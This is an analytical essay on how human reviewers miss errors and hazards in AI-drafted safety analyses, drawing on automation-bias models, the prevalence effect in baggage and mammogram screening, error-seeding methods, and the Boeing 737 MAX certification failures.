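| a | Share of the analyst's ability that survives reading the draft | 0.168 |
| g | Share of the usual time that the reviewer gets | 0.6 |

To find the expected quality for one reviewer, take any hazard. The draft includes it with probability q_AI, and Siddique assumes that the reviewer then always keeps it. The draft misses it with probability 1 − q_AI, and in that case the reviewer finds it with probability a × g × q_h. Adding the two cases gives

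Q = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × a × g × q_h

With his values, this is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.68. Out of 100 hazards, the draft lists 65, and the reviewer adds three of the missing 35. An analyst who never saw the draft would have found 85.

### How much depends on the assumed numbers

Siddique's values are illustrative rather than measured, but he says his qualitative conclusions hold for a wide range of values, a claim that is easy to test.

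Suppose that reading the draft does less harm, so that the reviewer can still find 90% of hazards, spends 60% of the effort looking for new ones and keeps 90% of the findings. Then a is 0.486. If the reviewer also gets 90% of the usual time, Q rises to 0.78. That is still seven points below 0.85, but it is a much weaker argument against draft-first review than a gap of 17 points.

A better draft closes the gap too. Setting Q equal to q_h and solving for q_AI gives the quality that a draft needs for draft-first review to match the unaided analyst:

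q_AI = q_h (1 − ag) / (1 − ag × q_h).

In the milder case the threshold is about 0.76. With Siddique's own values it is about 0.84, although his paper prints 0.74. An organisation that relied on the printed figure might adopt a model that found 75% of hazards and believe it had lost nothing, although the formula gives about 0.77 for the reviewed analysis.

No study described here measures q_AI, so nobody can say whether current models are above or below the threshold. Diemert and Weber's 64% doesn't support Siddique's 0.65, because it is the share of answers that contained something useful, while Siddique's figure is the share of all hazards that the draft includes. Measuring that share would take an agreed list of every hazard. Siddique doubts that anyone can produce one, since some failures come to light only after an incident and five experienced engineers will draw five different fault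 trees of the same system.

Most of the predicted loss comes from Siddique's assumption that reviewers put only 30% of their effort into looking for new hazards. The formula would give 0.95 if reading the draft had no effect and the reviewer had full time. It gives 0.68 instead, and this assumption accounts for about 17 of the 27 points lost. Siddique estimates the 30% from the general literature on automation bias. It would be one of the easier figures to measure, by recording how reviewers spend their time.

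He also assumes that an analyst with 30% of the time finds 30% as many hazards. In practice, analysts probably find the obvious hazards in the first hours. If an analyst instead finds a constant fraction of the remaining hazards each hour, one who finds 85% in the full time would find 43% in 30% of it. Applying this alternative to both the reviewer's divided effort and the shorter schedule raises Q only from 0.68 to 0.71, so the pessimistic result does not depend on his simpler assumption.

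Other simplifications are harder to quantify. The formula assumes that the analyst is as likely to find a hazard the model missed as any other hazard. The analyst's real chance is lower if both tend to miss the same obscure hazards, and higher if the analyst has worked on the plant and knows things about it that are missing from the model. The formula also leaves out false hazards, which take up reviewers' time and may lead engineers to protect against the wrong thing.

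Siddique cites field evidence that AI can make professionals worse at a task. In an experiment with 758 consultants (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023), AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. This result supports the general idea but doesn't measure *a*, because consultants can do worse by copying wrong answers as well as by overlooking missing ones.

### Analysing before reading the draft

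If reading the draft first narrows the reviewer's thinking, the obvious remedy is for the reviewer to analyse the system before seeing the AI's work. Siddique considers two ways to do this. In the first, which he calls independent analysis, people and the AI analyse the system separately, without seeing each other's work, and a lead analyst merges the results. In the second, a person completes an analysis and then asks the AI what is missing, so that the AI challenges the person's work.

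For independent analysis he calculates a quality of 0.88, but this assumes three human analysts, whereas the 0.68 for draft-first review assumes one reviewer. His formula for k analysts is

Q = 1 − ρ × s − (1 − ρ)(1 − q_h)^k (1 − q_AI).

Here ρ (0.3) is the extent to which people and AI share blind spots, and s (0.4) is the chance that everyone misses a hazard in a shared blind spot. One analyst working independently would reach about 0.84, compared with 0.68 for one draft-first reviewer. For three people, the figures are 0.88 and 0.73. A fair comparison uses the same number of people in each case, and it still favours working independently by about 15 points.

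The figure of 0.84 is odd, though, because it is lower than the 0.85 for the same analyst without AI, and merging two lists cannot produce fewer hazards than either one contains. The formula accounts for shared blind spots in the team's figure but not in the lone analyst's, so adding the AI's list probably helps more than these figures suggest.

When the AI challenges a finished human analysis, Siddique assumes that the analyst accepts 70% of its valid suggestions and that seeing the human's list narrows the AI's own search by 30%. The result is

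0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.90.

Siddique's figures make this look like the best option, since it needs only one analyst and scores higher than three working independently, but they treat time pressure inconsistently. His figure for draft-first review includes a 40% cut in time, while his formulas for the independent workflow and the human's initial analysis leave out time pressure, even though he says it affects both. The results change when every workflow has one person and the same amount of time, and the analyst's ability falls in proportion to the time available, as he assumes.

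| Workflow, one analyst | Full time | 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst without AI | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Reviewer reads the AI's draft first | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Analyst and AI work separately, then merge | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Analyst works first, then the AI challenges | 0.90 | 0.67 |

With full time, the order of work makes a difference of 14 to 20 points. With 60% of the time, having the AI challenge the analyst's list is no better than draft-first review. The hurried analyst's list is much shorter, and under the formula the AI's suggestions recover only about a third of the hazards missing from it. Merging two complete lists is less affected by the lost time, because the AI's whole list goes into the final document.

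The table also weakens Siddique's headline comparison, which sets a reviewer with 60% of the time against an analyst with all of it. If the analyst would have been rushed anyway, the draft raises quality from 0.51 to 0.68. Siddique would presumably reply that the draft causes the rush. The Idaho analysts' estimate that AI could save half the time is the kind of figure that leads managers to cut a schedule. Either point can be right, depending on whether an organisation still allows as much time as it used to.

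### What thinking first costs

Siddique gives an example in which managers cut the time for an analysis from 40 hours to 24. Draft-first review saves those 16 hours. An analyst who does a full analysis before asking the AI what is missing still spends the original 40 hours, plus the time to consider its suggestions. Three independent analysts take 120 hours, plus the time to merge their work.

Merging lists can be slow because people and models give the same thing different names. An early version of Tetteh and colleagues' tool reported complete disagreement between two models that had only used different names for the same controllers. Matching entries by shared words helped, but match rates were still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than when entries were compared by meaning. A lead analyst merging two lists of 150 entries by hand would face the same problem.

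An organisation can save time and keep its own analysis by restricting the AI to formatting, filling in templates and cross-referencing standards, while people identify the hazards. Siddique puts the quality of this arrangement at 0.84 and the saving at 30% of the time spent on such auxiliary work. Idaho National Laboratory describes roughly this use for its drafting tool. The boundary is hard to maintain, because a tool that fills in a hazard table from old reports can easily end up determining which hazards are listed.

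A quicker way to make reviewers think first would be to have them spend an hour or two listing the hazards they expect before they open the draft. Psychologists call a step like this a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think before they can rely on the machine's answer. Siddique cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which such steps significantly reduced over-reliance on AI advice. That is encouraging, but resisting a wrong answer on the screen is a different task from noticing that a list lacks an entry. Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers carry out hazard analyses under each workflow. Until somebody runs them, the size of the benefit and the hours it takes are guesses.

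Even a short list of hazards, written before the reviewer reads the draft, would make the review easier to audit. If the list contains ten hazards that the draft lacks, and only four of them appear in the signed document, somebody can ask why the reviewer left out the other six. Some may have been duplicates or mistakes. But if reviewers regularly drop good findings because the AI did not mention them, as Siddique expects, this record would show it.

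With a fuller list, the overlap between the analyst's list and the AI's gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Suppose the analyst lists 40 hazards, the AI lists 36, and 30 are on both lists. The AI found 30 of the analyst's 40, or 75%. If it found the same share of all the hazards, there are 36 / 0.75 = 48 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so both missed about two. An analyst who has already read the AI's draft can't make this estimate, because the overlap partly reflects copying.

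The true number of missing hazards is likely to be higher, because the calculation assumes that hazards the analyst overlooks are no harder than average for the AI to find. A model trained on engineers' writing may well miss the same hazards they do, and Slovic and colleagues list several that engineers missed before any AI was involved. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the designers had not kept the control cables of different safety systems apart, and a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. If neither the analyst nor the model identifies a hazard like that, the overlap between their lists looks as reassuring as it would if the hazard did not exist.

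## Airport baggage screening: how people miss rare errors, and how to measure it

Reviewers can't see a hazard that is missing from a list, but people also miss things that are in front of them, and they do so more often when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain what people are looking for. They have studied it mainly with baggage and cancer screening in mind, because almost every bag and mammogram is clear. If AI drafts keep improving, almost every claim a reviewer checks will be correct too. Airports have found a way to measure how many weapons their staff miss even though real weapons rarely turn up, and the same method could work for documents.

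### Rare tools, weapons and cancers

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to find tools in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

Wolfe has illustrated the effect with 20 bags that contain guns or knives. WBUR (2011) reported that a typical person in his experiments would miss about four of them in a stack of 40 bags, but eight or nine in a stack of 1,000.

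Training does not remove the effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) tested American screeners. According to Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, they searched five sets of bags, and banned objects were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners were better at spotting the objects in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when the objects were rare again.

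The most realistic test took place in a hospital. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms showing cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers (15 of 50). Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six in the laboratory, and seven were found by all six.

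Besides the difference in prevalence, the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study. But Evans and colleagues point out that radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

People can also miss a rare kind of target even when targets in general are common. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study in which people playing a baggage-screening game on their phones found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who corrects wrong numbers every day may therefore still be poor at catching an error that appears once a year, such as a conclusion that does not follow from its evidence.

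### A higher threshold for raising a problem

People could miss more rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from harmless things, or because they want more evidence before they report one. Researchers separate the two with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of real targets that somebody reports and F the share of clear cases that they wrongly report. The function z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Then

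sensitivity = z(H) − z(F), and threshold = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals did no better than novices. The true effect is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results.

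The mammogram readers may have had both problems. They wrongly flagged 20% of the cancer-free cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory. On these figures, their threshold was higher in the clinic (0.16, against −0.28) and their sensitivity was lower (1.37, against 1.79). If only the threshold had changed, readers with a 20% false-alarm rate would have missed about 17% of the cancers, not 30%. The calculation is rough because the difference in false alarms could be due to chance. Evans and colleagues also cite laboratory work by Gur's group, in which prevalence did not change how well radiologists separated diseased from healthy cases overall.

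Other experiments found a weaker effect. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many of the misses to people pressing the "nothing here" button too quickly, and reports far fewer misses when participants could correct their last answer. Allowing corrections did not eliminate the effect in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage. Hasty button-pressing should matter less in document review because reviewers can go back a page, though they can still decide too early that a section is fine.

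Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in studies where participants learned after every image whether they had been right. Someone who hears "correct, nothing there" hundreds of times learns not to expect a target. Document reviewers rarely get such feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate the problem for them. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and counted more borderline cases as targets when clear ones became rare. A reviewer of very clean drafts might likewise start objecting to harmless wording, which would look diligent but not improve safety.

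### What happens as drafts improve

Suppose a draft contains 40 errors and the reviewer catches 80% of them, which leaves eight. A better model halves the errors in the draft to 20. Because errors are now rarer, the reviewer catches only 70%, which leaves six. Halving the errors in the draft therefore cuts the errors in the signed document by only a quarter.

The detection rate would have to fall to 60% to cancel the improvement completely, and the prevalence effect is probably not that strong. In 1,000 of Wolfe's pictures, people would miss about 35 tools if 500 pictures contained one (7% of 500), and three if ten did (30% of ten). The share missed rises about fourfold, but there are only a fiftieth as many tools to miss. The effect is therefore not a reason to prefer a worse model.

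An old detection rate can be misleading. In the example, an organisation that measured a rate of 80% on last year's drafts would expect four errors to remain after this year's review, but six remain. A detection rate applies only to a particular combination of reviewer, model and type of document, so the organisation has to measure it again when the model changes.

In these experiments people looked at pictures, usually for seconds, which is a different task from reading a safety analysis. Caruso and colleagues describe the same effect in matching faces and identifying cancerous blood cells, so it is not confined to cluttered images. The strength of the effect in documents is an open question.

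Simple remedies have mostly failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they have not yet looked at. Wolfe told Scientific American, in *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, that people cannot overcome the effect by reminding themselves that a rare target is important. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies in 2007 and only one increased the detection of rare targets. In that one, the researchers interrupted the search with bursts of frequent targets and told people how they had done on those. This also increased false alarms.

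### Threat image projection

Many airports mix known targets into screeners' real work through threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe how the software chooses a position and angle for the threat and blends its colours and edges into the bag. The screener decides whether the bag in the combined image contains a threat, and the system gives the screener feedback and records a hit or a miss.

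The airport knows how many threats it inserted, so it can calculate each screener's hit rate on the job. Agence Europe reported that an EU regulation which took effect in February 2008 set performance requirements for these systems and required regular updates to the image library. Under current EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before resuming work. The Department for Transport's *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* (2016), Britain's list of approved images, was last updated in March 2025.

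At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners found 88% of the inserted threats. For the same study, 51 screeners judged 600 of the combined images and considered 34% unrealistic. Some showed a threat that seemed to pass through another object, or one placed where no terrorist would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners considered 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared with 8% of those inside bags. Since unrealistic threats are generally easier to spot, the 88% probably overstates the share of real weapons the screeners would find.

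The hit rate is still useful for comparing screeners, because those who detect more of the inserted threats also do better on a certification test. It is much less reliable as an absolute figure. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners, apparently from undercover tests at American airports. Those exercises also test the machines and procedures, so inattention cannot explain all the misses, but the contrast with the 88% hit rate is large.

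Inserted threats may also help screeners find real ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with a known T, followed by feedback, raised the share of the other Ts that students found, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. But when students had to look for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the added displays contained it. Further experiments suggested that the added displays helped by making targets seem more common, not by giving feedback. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports less encouraging experiments, in which inserting known cases improved sensitivity no more than having two people read each image.

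The system can also fail for administrative reasons. *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, found that almost 14% of airports submitted no results to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in 2013. The TSA also switched off the inserted threats on some new X-ray machines for an extended period because the software was incompatible. It used the results it received to replace images that were too easy and reconsider those that were too hard, but it did not look for national trends in what screeners missed. GAO (2016) recommended that the TSA collect complete data, and later recorded this as implemented.

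### Seeding errors in a document

Biro's team put four known errors into drafts for a single experiment with physicians. An organisation could do the same routinely. Someone other than the reviewer copies the draft, adds known errors to the copy and locks away a list of them. The reviewer works on the copy as usual. A third person then compares the reviewer's corrections with the list and calculates the detection rate for each kind of error.

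Each kind needs a different sort of seed. These examples use the reactor chapter from the Idaho trial and a typical hazard analysis.

| Kind of error | Possible seed |
|---|---|
| A value that contradicts its source | Change a leak-rate limit from 5,500 to 10,500 |
| Material true of another design | Add a sentence about emergency core cooling to a gas-cooled reactor |
| Missing content | Delete a hazard and every reference to it |
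| A conclusion that does not follow from its evidence | Cite a test at normal pressure as proof that a valve works at accident pressure |
| A fault already present in the source | Change the same figure in the draft and in the reviewer's copy of the source |

Deletions are the most important of these, because a test with only wrong numbers doesn't measure whether reviewers notice missing hazards. If Becker's result carries over to documents, such a test would also make reviewers better at spotting wrong numbers but not other errors.

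Suppose the reviewer finds 18 of 20 seeds. The detection rate is 90%, but 20 seeds are few, and the 95% interval runs from about 68% to 99%. The lower end is the value of d at which a reviewer would have only a 2.5% chance of finding 18 or more:

190d¹⁸(1 − d)² + 20d¹⁹(1 − d) + d²⁰ = 0.025.

The solution is d = 0.683. The upper end is the value of d at which the reviewer would have a 2.5% chance of finding 18 or fewer.

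The result also gives an estimate of how many real errors remain. If the reviewer also corrected 27 real errors, and real errors are as easy to find as seeds, the draft contained about 27 / 0.9 = 30, so about three remain. Given the interval, the number could be anywhere from none to about 13, a range that a manager hides by reporting only "90%".

The figures for individual kinds of error are even less certain. If the 20 seeds were four of each kind and both misses were deletions, the reviewer found two of the four deletions. The interval for that kind runs from 7% to 93%, which is too wide to be useful. Finding 180 of 200 seeds across ten documents would narrow the overall interval to about 85% to 94%, provided that the reviewer, the model and the type of document stayed much the same.

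### Estimating errors from two reviewers

An organisation that does not want to plant errors can have two people review the same draft separately and estimate the total from their overlap, as with the analyst's and the AI's hazard lists. If one finds 12 errors, the other finds ten, and six are on both lists, the estimated total is

12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together they found 16 different errors (12 + 10 − 6), so about four remain. With so few errors, the estimate is unstable. If only five had been on both lists, the estimated total would be 24 instead of 20.

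As with the hazard lists, the estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. This can happen even if they never speak to each other, because some errors are harder to find. In an invented example, a draft has 20 easy errors, of which each reviewer finds 80%, and 20 hard ones, of which each finds 10%. On average, each reviewer finds 18 errors, 13 of which the other also finds. The estimated total is 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25 errors. Together the reviewers have found 23, so about two errors seem to remain when there are actually 17.

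Studies that show one person the same image twice give mixed evidence on whether people repeatedly miss the same things. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people who saw one type of display twice missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, when chance predicted 6.8%. But Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, describe misses in a simple letter search as largely random, so that missing a target once did little to predict missing it again. A wrong digit in a table may be like the letters, in that a second look has a fresh chance of finding it, but a hazard that nobody in the industry has thought of is not. The two-reviewer estimate should therefore be most trustworthy for plain factual errors, and is better treated as a minimum for other errors.

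### Objections to seeding

Planted errors have a similar weakness, because the person choosing them may pick ones that are easier to find than real errors. Evans and colleagues partly avoided this because some of their 50 cancers came from mammograms that radiologists had originally read as clear, and in which the cancer was visible only in retrospect. An organisation could likewise record errors that reviewers missed in AI drafts but someone found later, and plant those, though this would still leave out errors that nobody has found.

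Seeding errors can also change how well reviewers perform. If a draft has 10 real errors and somebody adds 20, errors become three times as common, and the reviewer may become more alert. That is good for the document, but the measured rate will not apply to drafts without seeds. Evans and colleagues kept their inserted cases sparse for this reason. An organisation that wants to know how its reviewers normally perform should spread a few seeds over many documents, though this will take months. To keep reviewers alert, it should use more seeds and keep using them.

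The most obvious danger is that a seeded error stays in the document after the review. A projected gun exists only on the screener's display, and the inserted mammograms had fictitious names and were blocked from official reporting, but a seeded error is in text that looks ready to issue. A leftover deletion would be worse than a leftover wrong number, because the final document would contain no visible error for a reader to notice.

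The safest arrangement is never to issue the seeded copy. The organisation keeps the original draft and transfers only the reviewer's genuine corrections to it. Somebody has to check each transferred correction against the list of seeds before anyone signs, because a reviewer who believes a planted leak rate of 10,500 may change a correct figure elsewhere to match it. This check would be a small part of the work on a reactor safety analysis, which engineers spend months preparing, but for a reply to a patient it could take longer than writing the reply, so a clinic would do better to seed practice messages.

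## The Boeing 737 MAX: a safety assessment that passed human review

Seeding can measure how many errors a reviewer finds, but only errors that the reviewer could detect from the documents provided. In the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, some of the most important facts were in other documents or were not written down at all. People wrote the safety assessments, other people reviewed them, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, false sensor readings caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

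Two investigations examined the paperwork in detail. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent 18 months on *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

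### How a system safety assessment works

Engineers begin a system safety assessment by listing what the system does and how each function could fail, including by acting when it should not. They then classify each failure by its effect on the flight. This step, the functional hazard assessment, determines how rare each failure must be. The usual limits per flight hour are one in 1,000 for a minor failure, one in 100,000 for a major one, one in ten million for a hazardous one and one in a billion for a catastrophic one. The rest of the assessment must show that the design meets those limits.

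For classifications above "minor", rating a failure one step too low therefore allows it to happen 100 times as often. A reviewer who checks only the later calculations will find nothing wrong with them.

The FAA delegates much of the review to selected Boeing employees, who approve documents and make findings on its behalf under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. JATR counted about 1,500 people in Boeing's unit and 45, including 24 engineers, in the FAA office that oversaw it. The two numbers are not directly comparable because the FAA office did not have to repeat all of Boeing's work. But the office had only two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new engineers, and JATR doubted that this was enough.

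### How Boeing classified an MCAS failure

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. In a steep, high-speed test turn, pilots felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, although regulations require a smooth response. Boeing added MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to correct this. When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

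Boeing classified the loss of MCAS as minor. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, later reported that Boeing had classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as major. For manoeuvres outside normal flight, Boeing used the stricter class of hazardous, with its limit of one in ten million. But it also took credit for how rarely an aircraft flies that way, which it put at one in 1,000. The probability that the system itself could fail was then

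10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴,

or one in 10,000. The figure of one in 1,000 came from FAA guidance on flight tests. In JATR's view, the guidance intended it for choosing which cases to test, and using it in this calculation was not standard industry practice.

### Four seconds to respond

These classifications depended on the pilots. Boeing assumed that a pilot would take one second to recognise an unwanted activation and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move

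0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees,

which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome without difficulty.

The four seconds came from FAA guidance that told test pilots how long to wait before correcting a failure. JATR found no studies to support it. The three-second part goes back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots closely. A test pilot also knows which failure is coming, unlike an airline pilot on an ordinary flight. In a NASA study that JATR cites, airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance assumes, even when they expected the event. Yet manufacturers had to justify their recognition time only if it was under one second, so Boeing could use the standard figure without evidence.

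Boeing did have some evidence from a simulator test in November 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation. He found the result "catastrophic" because he could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing recorded this in an internal document in 2015 and repeated it in later versions but never told the FAA, though no rule required it to.

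The same document gives about four seconds as the typical response. One slow pilot does not disprove that average, but the risk depends on how often pilots respond too slowly. The limit for a major failure is one in 100,000 flight hours, and the limit for a catastrophic one is one in a billion. If major failures happened as often as their limit allows, and a slow response made them catastrophic, pilots would have to respond in time in all but one of every 10,000 cases, and nobody had shown that they could.

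### The redesign and the documents that stayed the same

During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed. It therefore extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit on stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser took about two seconds to reach the old limit and about nine to reach the new one. A pilot who took ten seconds to respond instead of four would now face 2.5 degrees of movement instead of about 1.1, whereas under the old limit it would have been 0.6 degrees in both cases.

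JATR compared the documents with the design that Boeing ended up certifying.

| Document | Did Boeing update it for low-speed MCAS? |
|---|---|
| Software requirements for MCAS | Yes. Revision C covered high speeds, D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with E |
| System safety assessment | No. It went no further than revision C of the requirements |
| Certification plans and some other submissions, including the preliminary safety assessment | No |
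| Analysis of single and multiple failures across the aircraft | No. It also covered revision C, and Boeing kept it as an internal document |

Boeing had reasons for not changing the safety assessment. It considered the high-speed case critical, presumably because moving the stabiliser by a given angle has less effect at low speed. It also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the stabiliser to its proper position each time. MCAS later activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight.

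A recent date on a safety document is weak evidence that its analysis matches the latest design. Boeing submitted revision F of one safety assessment in November 2016, about eight months after its managers approved the redesign, so a reviewer could easily have assumed the paperwork was current. But JATR found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after revision C of the requirements.

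Boeing did change the pilots' manual, but the change gave pilots less information. Boeing's managers approved the redesign on the morning of 30 March 2016. About three hours later, a Boeing pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the manual, and the official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not determine whether the Boeing pilot knew about it. According to the Indonesian accident report, a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake it for the older speed trim system, which also moves the stabiliser automatically but more slowly.

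### What a closer reading could have found

An attentive specialist could have caught at least one fault from the text. The safety assessment itself showed the credit of one in 1,000 for unusual flight, and someone who knew where the figure came from could have objected. JATR did so after a review that included two intensive weeks with Boeing's certification documents. (JATR's members also knew which system had been involved in two crashes, which made it easier to decide where to look.)

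A closer reading would have helped much less with the four-second assumption. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, while Boeing kept the important assumptions in internal documents. Even a reviewer who had found the figure would have recognised it as the FAA's own. Showing it was wrong would have required an experiment, such as putting ordinary airline crews in a simulator and causing the failure without warning. Boeing designed no human-factors tests for MCAS because nobody had marked it as needing them.

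The experiment would also have needed to include everything else that happens in the cockpit when a sensor fails. The documents did not analyse this, which is the clearest case of missing content. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor can set off several alerts at once, which may distract the crew from the moving stabiliser. Boeing had analysed what it considered the worst combination, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives false readings. It had already put that combination in the most severe class, catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. It never analysed the simpler case of one sensor giving false readings, which is more likely because it needs only one failure.

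The rules for modified aircraft made this gap easy to miss. They focused reviews on what a manufacturer changed and what the change affected. The sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, so the rules did not direct attention to them, even though they affected MCAS. JATR recommended adding "areas affecting a change" to the review. This would give reviewers a list made independently of the document, and such lists help people notice missing hazards.

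In December 2015, a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA asked colleagues whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016, an adviser to employees with this authority asked what would happen if the sensor gave a false reading, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. It did not shut down on either accident flight. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that Boeing had not investigated such concerns thoroughly enough. Thinking of the missing hazard was not sufficient, because somebody also had to check the colleague's answer against the design.

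Boeing had recorded other information but spread it over many documents. Most were updates of documents for the previous 737, so no single one described what MCAS did, which signals it used and how far it could move the stabiliser. A patient reader with all of them could, in principle, have put the description together. But after the Lion Air crash, a draft FAA review concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the whole system from the safety assessment alone. JATR recommended that the FAA refuse function descriptions that are split among several documents, a rule reviewers can apply even if they don't know what information they are missing.

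Finally, some reviewers lacked the time or position to act on what they read. The FAA received the hazard information too late to influence the design. Boeing's own reviewers had to try to resolve difficulties internally before involving FAA specialists, and JATR found signs of undue pressure on them. The FAA had originally retained approval of two safety assessments related to MCAS. According to an investigator's report published with the Indonesian accident report, the FAA accepted one in December 2016 but delegated the approval to Boeing. In January 2017, it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. More careful reading by the FAA's engineers would not have helped with that final version, because they were no longer responsible for approving it. The FAA certified the aircraft two months after the rejection.

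### Withheld information, delegation or engineering assumptions

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes several causes but puts much of the blame on a "culture of concealment" at Boeing and on an FAA that had grown too close to the company. Its best evidence is a record of a 2013 meeting where Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system, and a Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed.

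Boeing replied in 2020 that it had told the FAA about MCAS repeatedly, by name, and had described it as new. The committee's staff accepted that the FAA had received such information but wrote that they could not easily tell deception from poor judgement. Knowing that MCAS existed was of limited use without details such as its inputs and how far it could move the stabiliser, and JATR concluded that the certification documents would not have given FAA specialists those details.

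The case against delegation is strongest if FAA specialists would have noticed the danger, and JATR thought they probably would have. If they had fully understood MCAS, they would likely have opened a formal inquiry into this new use of the stabiliser. That inquiry would likely have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots control with the column. But JATR did not think extensive delegation is unsafe in itself if the regulator stays involved. Aviation authorities around the world delegate work this way because manufacturers employ many of the people who understand the aircraft.

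In February 2021, the Transportation Department's Inspector General reported in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA had still ended up with a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. This was partly because the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in existing aircraft models. If so, the same misunderstanding could have arisen under that process even with an honest manufacturer and a diligent regulator.

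The engineering assumptions seem to be the most basic cause, because they made a single-sensor design look acceptable. The missing analysis would have mattered much less if pilots had corrected every activation within four seconds. But the simulator result that Boeing withheld was strong evidence against that assumption, and delegation left fewer outsiders who could ask for it. More candour alone might not have been enough, because the FAA's specialists would also have had to doubt their own agency's guidance.

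### What changed after the crashes

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, and Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors. The FAA appointed an independent team of safety, system and flight-test experts to evaluate the redesign, as described in the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

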